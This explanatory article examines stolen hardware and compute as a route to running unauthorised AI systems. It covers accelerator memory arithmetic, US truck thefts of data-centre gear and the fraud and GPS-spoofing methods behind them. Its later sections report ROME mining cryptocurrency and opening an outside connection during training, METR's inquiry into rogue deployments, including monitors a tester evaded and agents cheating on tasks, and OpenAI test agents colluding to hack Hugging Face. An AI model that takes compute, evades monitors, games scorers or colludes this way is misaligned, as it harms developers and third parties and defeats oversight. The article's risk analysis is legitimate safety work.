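# Stolen compute and hardware as a route to running unauthorised AI systems

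## What it takes to run an AI system on stolen hardware

An AI model needs physical machines to run on, and theft is one way to get the use of them. Stolen hardware means processors or servers physically taken from their owner. Stolen compute is a wider term for processing power used without the owner's permission, whether or not any machine moves. An AI system is unauthorised if either the model's owner or the machine's owner has not given permission for it to run.

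The subject involves both ordinary crime, such as cargo theft and computer hacking, and AI safety research, where researchers worry that a capable system could end up running where its developer can neither watch it nor switch it off. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of such a system running on hardware stolen from an AI developer. The known cases each involve only part of that scenario. Thieves have taken servers from trucks, criminals have run models on hijacked machines, and AI agents have used computing power that nobody had given them.

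### Accelerators, servers and racks

Running a large model takes an enormous number of multiplications, and the processor in an ordinary computer does them too slowly. An accelerator is a processor built for this arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU. "Chip" and "GPU" here also mean an accelerator. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, which limits how large a model it can hold. According to NVIDIA, the H200, a successor to the H100, has 141 GB of this memory and draws up to 700 watts.

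A server is a metal case that holds several accelerators, usually eight, as in NVIDIA's DGX H100, along with ordinary processors, storage drives, fans and power supplies. Fast links inside the case let the accelerators share one model between them. A newer eight-chip server, the DGX B300, weighs 168 kg and is 90 cm deep, according to NVIDIA. Two people would struggle to lift it, but a pallet truck and a van would be enough to move it. It has twelve power inlets at 200 to 240 volts, draws 14.5 kW and needs incoming air between 10 and 30 °C.

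A rack is a tall cabinet that holds servers. In the older arrangement, the servers are separate machines. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four DGX B300s in one rack, for a total of about 56 kW. In a rack-scale system, the whole cabinet works as one computer. The GB300 NVL72 has 72 accelerators spread over 18 trays, and fans alone cannot cool it. In Lenovo's version, liquid removes 118 kW of heat and air removes another 18 kW. The GB300 NVL72's predecessor weighed 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*.

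So the newest equipment is also the hardest to use after a theft. Some of it can be cooled without a water supply from the building, using a unit listed in the datasheet *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), but the electricity is harder to improvise.

### What is missing from a stolen accelerator

A stolen accelerator, such as an H100, contains no usable model. A trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights, and running it to get answers is called inference. Before inference can start, the server must copy the weights from a storage drive into the accelerators' memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A new server ships without weights, but one taken out of service might still have them on its drives, which is one reason to encrypt stored weights.

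Whoever steals the hardware must get the model's weights from another source. They can download the weights of an open-weight model, which the developer has published, but would have to steal those of a closed model, which the developer keeps private while selling access over the internet. A 525 GB file takes about 70 minutes to download over a one-gigabit line and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Software is the easiest requirement to meet. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang load a model's weights and handle requests, and NVIDIA lists both as compatible with Mistral Large 3, a large open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The available power and cooling depend on the building. A model can answer questions typed at the machine itself without a network connection, but most things a thief or a runaway agent might want from it, such as serving customers or breaking into other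 computers, require one. An ordinary connection is enough because text uses very little bandwidth.

### Three kinds of theft, three kinds of taker

The most direct method is to steal the hardware from a truck, warehouse or data centre. A thief can also break into a server or account over a network and run programs on it remotely. Someone inside a developer's systems can use the developer's own machines without permission. Diversion differs from theft because the buyer pays for the chips lawfully, then moves them to a person or country not approved to receive them. The seller loses nothing, but the chips still end up unmonitored.

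The thief may be an outsider, an insider or an AI agent. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, such as an employee or a contractor. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions on a computer, such as writing and running programs, and it may already be running on a developer's accelerators. The table lists what each kind of thief would still need to obtain after the theft.

| | Outside thief | Insider | AI agent |
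|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware carried off | Weights, software, power, cooling, network link | The same, unless the insider has also copied weights | People to move and install the machines, then all that a thief lacks |
| Machines hijacked remotely | Weights and software | Weights and software | Weights (a copy of its own, or an open model's) and software |
| Developer's own machines | A way in; after that, perhaps only access to the weights | Little beyond a way to stay unnoticed | Little beyond a way to stay unnoticed |

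An AI agent is at its greatest disadvantage when the job requires physical work, because it would have to hire or deceive people to transport the hardware and connect the power. It already runs on its developer's machines, which have electricity and cooling, but it lacks secrecy there.

The table leaves out how long the system can keep running, which favours physical theft over hijacking. A hijacked machine still belongs to its owner, who may notice the load or the bill and can shut the intruder out. Physically stolen hardware is much harder to get running, but once it is running, the former owner cannot turn it off. Anyone who wants to run a model for months without interruption therefore has some reason to prefer physical theft, despite the extra difficulty.

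### How good a model can a thief download?

Stolen hardware matters even without stolen weights, because the best downloadable models are months rather than years out of date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open model's score on a common index of tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score in early September. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

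The 93-day figure depends a good deal on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. An average over a longer period is steadier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months, counting an open model as having caught up when the closed model was no longer significantly better. The lag was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

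These estimates may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. It also notes that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that held for Raschka's index, Kimi would be closer to six months behind than three.

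Open models seem to lag somewhat further behind in computer hacking, the ability most relevant to stolen compute. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The lag may widen. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, as American rules on renting out chips tighten and closed developers make it harder to train on their models' answers.

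For now, a fair estimate is that open-weight models trail the best systems by three to seven months, with the upper end the safer assumption for hacking. A thief who wants the very best system must therefore still steal its weights, but open-weight models are recent enough to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

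### One model, three machines

How much hardware does such a model need? Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an open-weight model dated 5 November 2026, makes a convenient example. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights. The memory they take up follows from one line of arithmetic:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights take up about 1,050 GB at 8 bits per parameter and about 525 GB at 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 rounds every number more coarsely, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Developers often publish models in both forms.

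Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it consists of many sub-networks and uses only some of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). About 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This cuts the computation per token by a factor of about twenty but does not reduce the memory required, because the next token may need different sub-networks, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

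| Machine | Accelerator memory | 4-bit weights (525 GB) | 8-bit weights (1,050 GB) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s (one server) | 640 GB | Fit | Do not fit | 10.2 kW maximum |
| Eight H200s (one server) | 1,128 GB | Fit easily | Fit on paper, 78 GB to spare | About 10.2 kW maximum |
| GB300 NVL72 (one rack) | 20 TB | Fit many times over | Fit many times over | 132 to 140 kW |

The figures for the H100 server come from NVIDIA's datasheet, and those for the H200 server come from NVIDIA's *DGX H200*. The rack's memory figure is also from NVIDIA, and its power figure is from *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72*. NVIDIA's newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has only slightly more memory, which NVIDIA lists as 20.7 TB.

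Running a model takes memory beyond its weights. The model keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the text it is processing, and the cache grows with every token. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a hardware calculator for the previous model in the series, puts the cache at 352 KB per token, adds 2.5 GB for the running software, and treats only 90% of the accelerators' memory as usable. If Large 4 is similar, the eight H200s have about 1,015 GB of usable memory, slightly too little for the 8-bit version. The eight H100s have 576 GB, which leaves a little under 50 GB for the cache after the 4-bit weights and the software. That is enough for some 138,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, shared among all the conversations going on at once.

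Even that may be generous, because files in 4-bit formats store scaling factors beside the rounded numbers and are usually somewhat larger than the simple calculation suggests. The difference could use up the spare memory on the H100 server. For the 4-bit version, a careful thief would want the H200 server or two linked H100 servers.

The method can be checked against Mistral Large 3, an older and smaller model. Mistral AI says it has 675 billion parameters, so it should need 675 GB at 8 bits, slightly too much for eight H100s, and about 338 GB at 4 bits. The published guidance matches these estimates. LLM Stats' *Mistral Large 3 (675B Instruct 2512)* lists a server of H200s or newer B200s for the 8-bit version, and LLM Stats' *Mistral Large 3 (675B Instruct 2512 NVFP4)* lists a server of H100s or older A100s for the 4-bit version.

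The server draws up to 10.2 kW, about as much as a powerful electric shower. Running continuously, it uses up to 245 kWh a day and turns it into heat that has to be removed, but a workshop with a decent electricity supply could handle the load and the heat. A GB300 rack draws as much as thirteen such servers.

### Why running a model takes so much less than making one

Mistral AI trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, according to LLM Stats. That is 375 eight-chip servers, drawing up to about 3.8 megawatts in total, while one such server can run the trained model.

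Some of the difference comes from the work per token. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and inference takes two. The number of tokens matters more, since a factor of three is too small to explain 375 servers. A training run processes trillions of tokens before the model is useful, whereas inference takes only the computation needed for the text someone wants.

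Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A server of eight H200s has a quoted peak of 32 petaflops, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. It would take almost six years to repeat that training at peak speed, but no real training run reaches that speed, so several decades is more realistic. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is eleven times higher. But inference on Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active parameters, takes roughly 10¹¹ operations per token, so the same server could produce about 3,000 tokens a second across all its conversations at one per cent of its peak speed.

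Training also needs more memory than running a model. It has to store the weights, a correction to each parameter and running averages of those corrections, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A model the size of Large 4 would need nearly 17 TB, the memory of fifteen H200 servers, before processing any tokens.

The size of a theft is therefore a poor guide to how capable a system the thief can run. One server, though useless for training a frontier model, can run an open model that is a few months behind the frontier. That server would support only a handful of busy agents at a time, far fewer than a self-sustaining population of AI systems might include.

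The strongest reason to doubt that anyone would run a model on stolen hardware is that the legal alternatives are cheap. Mistral AI sells access to Large 4 at $2.10 per million tokens of output, and a thief who is satisfied with a weaker model can buy a gaming card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. Saving money is therefore a weak motive for running a model on a stolen server rather than selling the server. Privacy is a better motive, because a thief who has the machine and the model's weights avoids both the companies that sell access, which can look at customers' requests and close their accounts, and the shops and cloud providers that keep a record of who paid.

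## Thefts of data-centre hardware from trucks in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Most people who steal data-centre hardware seem to want to sell it. Since 2025, thieves in the United States have stolen single truckloads of computer equipment worth $10 million or more, often because a warehouse gave the load to the wrong driver. Nobody has publicly reported finding any of the stolen equipment running an AI system.

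### A false driver in Salt Lake City

In September 2025 a man walked into a shipping company in Salt Lake City and claimed to be the driver assigned to take a trailer to El Paso, Texas. The company gave him the trailer, which held 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules, together worth $31 million. Todd Frankel reported the theft in the Washington Post in March 2026. *How cargo thieves are stealing millions of dollars in tech hardware* (mahatmakanejeeves, 2026), a forum post, reposts his article at length.

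The man had agreed to let the company track his phone, a common request for expensive loads. The first sign of trouble was apparently the loss of the phone's signal about an hour outside El Paso. Days later the trailer turned up empty in Irwindale, near Los Angeles, some 800 miles to the west. Either the truck went almost to its destination before turning west, or the phone travelled without the cargo.

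The load's $31 million value is too low for the "40 AI server racks" to have held an enormous amount of computing power. Overhaul, a freight-security firm, puts a flagship AI rack at about $3 million, according to Finance.ua's *В США похитили оборудование для ИИ и дата-центров*, so 40 of them would cost $120 million. At 1.36 tonnes each, they would also weigh about 54 tonnes, and the federal limit for a loaded truck is about 36 tonnes, including the truck. The racks must have been simpler, partly filled or empty. At $286 apiece, the memory modules alone would account for the full $31 million, so the load may have contained few accelerators or none.

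Officials did not know how the man got the job, but there are well-known ways to do it. Shippers often find a truck through a freight broker, a firm that matches loads with trucking companies, and the shipper and trucking company may never meet. A thief can send a phishing email to a broker or trucking company, take over its account, and bid for a real load in its name. An accomplice then collects the load, or the thief passes the job to an honest driver (double-brokering) with altered paperwork that sends the load elsewhere. The FBI described these methods in an April 2026 advisory, according to RedState's *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026). Some thieves instead buy a legitimate carrier's federal registration number, according to TechSpot.

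Calling a carrier's verified number to check does not always help. Verisk CargoNet (2026), which collects reports of cargo theft, warned that criminals had begun taking over carriers' internet phone systems, which lets them answer those calls. Finance.ua, citing Ars Technica, reports that thieves used deception, false documents or double-brokering in 92% of thefts of expensive hardware.

Thieves do much of this work by email and telephone, and the driver need not be complicit. An AI agent would therefore need less human help with the theft than with installing the machines afterwards, though no known case involves an agent.

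### Two thefts in Reno

The Reno theft of July 2025 required hardly any deception. A little after midnight, a thief backed a truck cab up to a parked trailer, hooked it up and drove away within 14 minutes. Frankel, citing a police report, put the contents at $9.5 million in Apple products and $6 million in AMD chips. AMD makes ordinary processors as well as accelerators, and it is unclear from the report which were stolen. The warehouse had no fence or guards, according to a person familiar with the case cited in FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada*. A manager arrived to find the trailer missing, and police later recovered it, without the goods, in Madera, California, about 280 miles away.

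A second Reno theft, in 2026, was much larger, at $38 million, but is the least documented of the big losses. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* gives the city, the year and the value, but describes the cargo only as gear, so it could have been accelerators, memory, cable or a mixture. The article does not report how the thieves took the load, when anyone noticed, or whether police recovered any of it.

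### The escort cars

By June 2026 some shippers were sending guards with their trailers, and thieves had found a way to separate the two. A car struck the vehicle escorting a trailer with $13 million of server equipment to Fayetteville, Georgia. The escorts, who included off-duty police officers, had to stop, and the trailer drove on without them. A car also struck the escort of a trailer taking about $10 million of server-rack components from California to Texas. Both accounts come from an NBC News investigation, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*.

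The guards on the Georgia load could tell immediately that they had lost contact with it. The tracking system for the Texas load kept showing the planned route for a long time, according to Finance.ua. None of these accounts reports that police recovered either load.

WIRED had reported a very similar pair of attacks in August. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of that investigation, *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, one driver rear-ended an escort car and fled, while another spun an escort off the road with a manoeuvre police use to end car chases. Investigators suspected the truck drivers, who kept going. The carriers' registration numbers had also recently changed hands.

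These reports may describe only two thefts rather than four, since WIRED and NBC shared a source, Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who investigates cargo theft. The trucks in WIRED's report were travelling from Silicon Valley to Southern California rather than to Georgia and Texas, but a truck heading east could well pass through Southern California first. WIRED could not verify the attacks independently. Two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks, one from an escort company and the other from law enforcement.

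### Six pallets from Oakland

On 29 August 2026, a truck with a food-transport company's logo collected six pallets of NVIDIA hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. The cargo was reportedly worth $11.4 million. Investigators followed the truck's route south, through several stops that each lasted hours, but lost the trail in San Bernardino County. The buyers noticed in early September that their order had not arrived. Police received a report on 13 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026). By 9 November, police had not announced any arrests or recovered cargo, according to RedState.

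Two weeks is enough time to drive a load anywhere in the country, unpack it and put it in a shipping container. The delay also means that nobody at either end of the journey was watching the shipment closely.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* describes the cargo as GPUs, but police have not confirmed the type of hardware or its value. Infobae's *Un camión con USD 11,4 millones en equipos de Nvidia desapareció* (2026) found no product or model named in the reports. NVIDIA also sells network switches and cables, so the pallets may not have held any GPUs.

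An earlier case is better evidence that thieves take the chips themselves. Federal prosecutors charged six men from Southern California over thefts worth up to $22 million (SFist, *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million*, 2025). The alleged haul included $7 million of NVIDIA chips from a warehouse in Burlingame, California, in December 2024, the day before they were due at a factory of the server maker Super Micro. It also included $100,000 of Apple watches, which is some evidence that the aim was not to build a computing cluster.

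David Warrick of Overhaul describes the gangs as international syndicates with people inside warehouses and trucking firms. The Burlingame timing fits that description. A theft in Fremont, California, in September 2026 fits it less well. The thieves took two trailers, at least one with NVIDIA branding, and got about 18 tonnes of sand, a dummy load for truck testing. Police recovered both trailers nearby. Some thieves may simply choose trailers by their branding, without knowing what is inside.

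### What the loss figures include

NBC's figure of more than $100 million since June 2026 covers data-centre equipment in general. IBTimes UK lists servers, fibre-optic cable, memory chips, copper wire and Bitcoin-mining machines. Tom's Hardware notes that NBC does not mention GPUs by name, though some of the servers probably contained them. Thieves have also taken parts that a data centre needs but that cannot run a model on their own. In April, before the period NBC's total covers, they took 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules on their way from Mississippi to Texas.

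CargoNet's totals are broader still, covering all stolen cargo, including energy drinks and tyres. The annual and first-quarter figures below appear in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026).

| Reported loss | Period | Goods included | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | Since June 2026 | Data-centre equipment, including cable and copper | IBTimes UK, from NBC |
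| Over $150 million | 2026 | AI equipment, by Overhaul's estimate | Finance.ua |
| $725 million | 2025 | All cargo, 3,594 thefts | Rogelberg, from CargoNet |
| $132 million | January to March 2026 | All cargo, 767 thefts | Rogelberg, from CargoNet |
| $304.6 million | April to June 2026 | All cargo, 677 thefts | Tom's Hardware, from CargoNet |

Thefts fell by 26% between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their estimated value more than doubled. A few very large loads can have that effect. The Salt Lake City trailer alone made up about 4% of the losses for 2025, a year with almost 3,600 thefts.

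The precise totals are less reliable. On 1 July 2026 Verisk CargoNet put losses for the first half of the year at over $359 million, but its two quarterly figures add up to about $437 million, presumably because more reports came in. FreightWaves cited CargoNet for a 2024 total of more than $1 billion, but a 60% rise to $725 million in 2025 implies only about $450 million in 2024. The FBI's figure for 2025 is also nearly $725 million, which suggests that it comes from the same source as CargoNet's. According to Techstrong.it, the true losses could be many times higher because police may record a stolen load as vehicle theft or property crime.

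### Why trackers fail

A GPS tracker works out its position from satellite signals, then sends that position to its owner over a mobile network. A thief can interfere with either step or separate the tracker from the cargo.

In Reno, a detective found the trailer's tracker in the dirt beside the motorway, with its wires hanging out. In Salt Lake City, the tracker was the thief's own phone, which he could switch off or give to somebody else. For the Texas load, the tracking application received false coordinates. The thieves could have transmitted imitation satellite signals or used software to feed the application an invented position. Using software is easier if the application runs on a driver's phone, but the published accounts do not establish which method they used.

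Jamming is cruder than supplying false coordinates, which raise no alarm as long as they look like a plausible journey. A jammer drowns out the satellite or mobile signal, so the position stops updating, and that gap can raise an alarm. Police found radio jammers in a 2022 raid on the home of the two alleged ringleaders in the Burlingame case, though SFist does not link the jammers to a particular theft.

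Even an accurate signal from a trailer may come too late to recover the cargo. In both Reno and Salt Lake City, the thieves emptied the trailer before anyone found it. A tracker that survived on either trailer would have led police to the cargo only if they had arrived before the thieves unloaded it.

A tracker did work in June 2026, when thieves took a trailer with about $300,000 of copper wire in Alabama. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* reports that the embedded GPS unit kept transmitting all the way to the Chicago area. Police recovered the trailer at a truck yard there, along with another containing about $1 million of power equipment for data centres. The tracking succeeded because the thieves had neither disabled the unit nor unloaded the copper.

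Some freight companies now attach trackers to the goods themselves, so they can follow the goods even after thieves empty the trailer. FLS Transportation Services does this with high-value loads, according to TechSpot. But thieves who unpack the goods can find the tracker, and a steel shipping container may block its signals. The owner of any GPS tracker must also trust the position it sends, which is one reason for the interest in timed location checks on the chips themselves.

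### The serial number in São Paulo

A graphics card stolen in Brazil was discovered without the help of a tracking device. In September, two pallets of NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, disappeared from Guarulhos airport in São Paulo the day after they cleared customs. The cards were worth about $470,000. Police suspected two forklift operators of taking the pallets from the warehouse and a third airport employee of helping them get past the electronic release controls.

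One of the cards then appeared for sale on the online marketplace OLX for more than $6,000. The advert included clear photographs of the serial number, which investigators used to link the card to the missing shipment. Each card's serial number is unique, so it can link the card to a shipment even after several changes of owner.

The method depends on a careless seller. A thief who crops the photograph or sells privately gives investigators nothing to check, and the whereabouts of the other cards remain unclear. A serial number also cannot transmit anything, so it identifies a card only once someone looks at the label.

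### What a stolen load could run

Tom's Hardware gives a US price of about $550,000 for a DGX B300 server, which has eight accelerators. If the six Oakland pallets held only complete servers of this type, $11.4 million would buy 20 of them, with 160 accelerators in total. At the weight given earlier, they would come to 3.4 tonnes, or 560 kg per pallet, which is at least plausible.

Olaf Groth, a professor at UC Berkeley's business school, gave $550,000 as the price of one chip, and both RedState and Tom's Hardware repeated the figure. That figure matches the price of the whole server. If one chip did cost that much, the estimate would fall from 160 accelerators to 20.

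Judging by the memory per chip in NVIDIA's GB300 rack, each server would have about 2.2 TB of memory. On the earlier assumptions about overhead, that would fit the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 and leave room for about 2.7 million tokens of working text. If each AI agent used 100,000 tokens, one server could hold about 26 agents, and all 20 servers around 500. These estimates consider only memory, and the agents might run slowly. Running all 20 servers would also require 290 kW, far more than an ordinary workshop can supply.

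That is a high estimate for Oakland, because it assumes that the cargo's entire value was in working servers. The same calculation does not work for the $13 million Georgia load if it weighed hundreds of pounds, as IBTimes UK reported, because two DGX B300s would weigh about 740 pounds and cost only $1.1 million. Either the reported weight is wrong or the trailer held something worth far more per pound, such as loose accelerators or memory.

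The theft matters even if the 20-server estimate is inaccurate, because a thief who kept one server and sold the rest could still run a recent open model.

### Where the stolen goods go

Investigators and freight firms say the motive is resale. Keith Lewis of CargoNet told Techstrong.it that organised groups look for goods that have a high resale value and sell easily. The mix of stolen copper, cooling equipment, Apple products and servers supports his account, since anyone trying to run AI systems would have little use for most of it.

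American rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, where a DGX B300 costs more than $1.1 million, about twice its American price. That gives thieves a good reason to export stolen servers, especially since stolen goods usually sell at a steep discount. But the price gap shows only that exporting would be profitable, and the same Chinese buyers can also be supplied with servers that were bought lawfully and then diverted.

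Claims that the stolen goods go abroad vary in quality. The headline of Tom's Hardware's article on the NBC investigation states as fact that thieves are sending hardware to China, but the article reports this as the belief of law-enforcement officials. Scott Cornell of the Transported Asset Protection Association estimates that six or seven in ten stolen loads go overseas, but his estimate covers all kinds of cargo. Verified Carrier has seen suspicious activity linked to American cargo theft in India, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Colombia and Moldova. Because the company vets trucking firms, those may be the places where the fraudsters work rather than where the goods end up.

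Location signals from stolen components are better evidence of where the hardware goes. Pachuca and other freight investigators told WIRED that these signals suggest many shipments end up overseas. The published summaries do not identify the devices, dates or countries, so outsiders cannot check the claim or connect it to a particular theft. IBTimes UK notes that the destinations of individual shipments are not public.

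Some stolen equipment stays in the United States. According to erek, in *Fort Bend County Deputies Seize $700K in Stolen Dell Servers*, thieves took Dell servers in Chandler, Arizona, and an online listing led investigators to a storage unit near Katy, Texas, where deputies seized $700,000 worth. California police recovered eight pallets of network switches made for Meta, worth $550,000. These recoveries don't show what share of stolen hardware is exported, because American police are much more likely to find goods that never left the country. At least some hardware is probably exported, given the prices and the reported signals, but nobody has publicly traced any of the large loads described here to a foreign buyer.

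The buyer of a stolen server is more likely to run a model on it than the thief is. New hardware in transit doesn't contain any AI developer's model weights, so the buyer would still have to get a model elsewhere.

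## AI agents that took computing power without permission: Alibaba's ROME and METR's 2026 inquiry

An AI agent working inside its developer's cluster can take over accelerators without anyone physically stealing them. In late 2025, a team training an agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud's servers wrote in its technical report on the model, *Let It Flow* (2025), that the agent had used some of the team's accelerators to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to. Mining means doing calculations that a cryptocurrency's network rewards with new coins.

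### What ROME did

ROME builds on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Its developers were training it to do software work that takes many steps, such as finding a bug, editing the code, running the program and trying again. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt took place in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what an agent's commands can reach.

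Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall first flagged a burst of traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an outside hacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, so staff compared their times with ROME's activity logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the logs contained the commands responsible.

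ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had reserved for its own work, which took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This kind of connection can let someone outside send commands to the machine. Neither action was part of a task or needed to complete one. The sandbox software had rules for outgoing traffic, but they evidently did not stop this connection.

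The team concluded that these were "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. An action is instrumental if it serves another goal, as when an agent gets more computing power to finish a task. That explains the mining poorly, since coins would not have raised ROME's score and the mining used GPUs that its training needed. ROME may instead have reproduced commands from its training data, which included terminal sessions from developer forums. The team describes no experiment to decide between the two explanations.

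Mining evidently did not require exceptional ability. ROME completed only about a quarter of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

In response, the team changed the training data. It collected examples of unsafe behaviour, built a system that plants hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks, and generated safe solutions for ROME to learn from. The account gives no rate of misbehaviour before or after the changes, so it is hard to judge whether they worked.

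ROME's case is an example of stolen compute inside a developer's own cluster, but the computing power went to a mining program rather than a copy of ROME. The team did not report that any copy of the model left its servers, or that ROME controlled a wallet, spent any coins or tried to keep itself running, so retellings in which ROME escapes and earns its own money go beyond the report. The team also did not say how many GPUs the mining used, or for how long.

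### What METR means by a rogue deployment

An agent with similar access might start an AI system instead of a mining program. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls this a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In early 2026 it assessed whether agents could start one at Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. It published the results in May, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises them.

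The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also collected incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions or hidden what they had done. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying what a hostile model might try.

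METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

### Means, motive and opportunity

The motive METR identified is simply to finish the task. Developers train agents to do this, and extra computing power can help because an agent's computing budget is usually limited. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk, describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit. Claude searched online and used a free model instead. On one very hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts.

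80,000 Hours describes rogue deployments as a way for models to pursue their own goals, but the incidents in METR's evidence mostly involve agents overstepping their limits to complete a hard task, or to appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Coding agents could take computing power because they often act with all the permissions of the employee who starts them, including permission to start jobs on cloud machines. Rein found that some of these jobs at Anthropic could run outside the system that monitors agents, with enough computing power for about one copy of an existing frontier model. Obtaining the model's weights would be harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them. An agent might manage without the weights by running an open-weight model, or by sending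 extra requests to the copies that the company already runs.

To have the means, an agent would need to be able to take as much computing power as the employee could, set up other agents on it and hide this from casual oversight. METR judged that agents could do all three. They were already completing software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check.

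The evidence of opportunity is strongest for Anthropic, the first company to let an outside tester try this, but even there it mainly shows what a skilled person could find. Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. Current models do much of their planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR thought a model would find it very hard to do the same.

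### Why an investigation would probably end it

Rein expected Anthropic to catch a misbehaving Claude within a few days, or weeks at most. One unauthorised job might go unnoticed, but anything useful takes many actions, and each leaves traces in cloud logs, billing records or network monitoring. Once staff investigate, they can compare those traces with the agent's transcripts and command histories, and the agent would need all of these records to be consistent to avoid being caught.

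Agents were bad at this kind of work. They gave incoherent justifications and drew attention to themselves by checking whether their sabotage had worked. Rein also compiled 16 attack strategies that would work and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

This protection depends on the company looking, and on agents continuing to show poor judgement. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Anthropic was already fixing the weaknesses Rein found, according to 80,000 Hours, but it is unclear how well the fixes work. METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own document.

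### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

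OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

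This was not a rogue deployment by METR's definition, because OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, although it did not know what they were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible.

The agents used several outside machines without permission, and also started programs of their own on OpenAI's systems.

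| Machine or account | What the agents used it for |
|---|---|
| 41 Hugging Face servers that process datasets | Running commands, collecting credentials and data |
| Two clusters connected to Hugging Face's systems | Starting new containers (isolated programs) |
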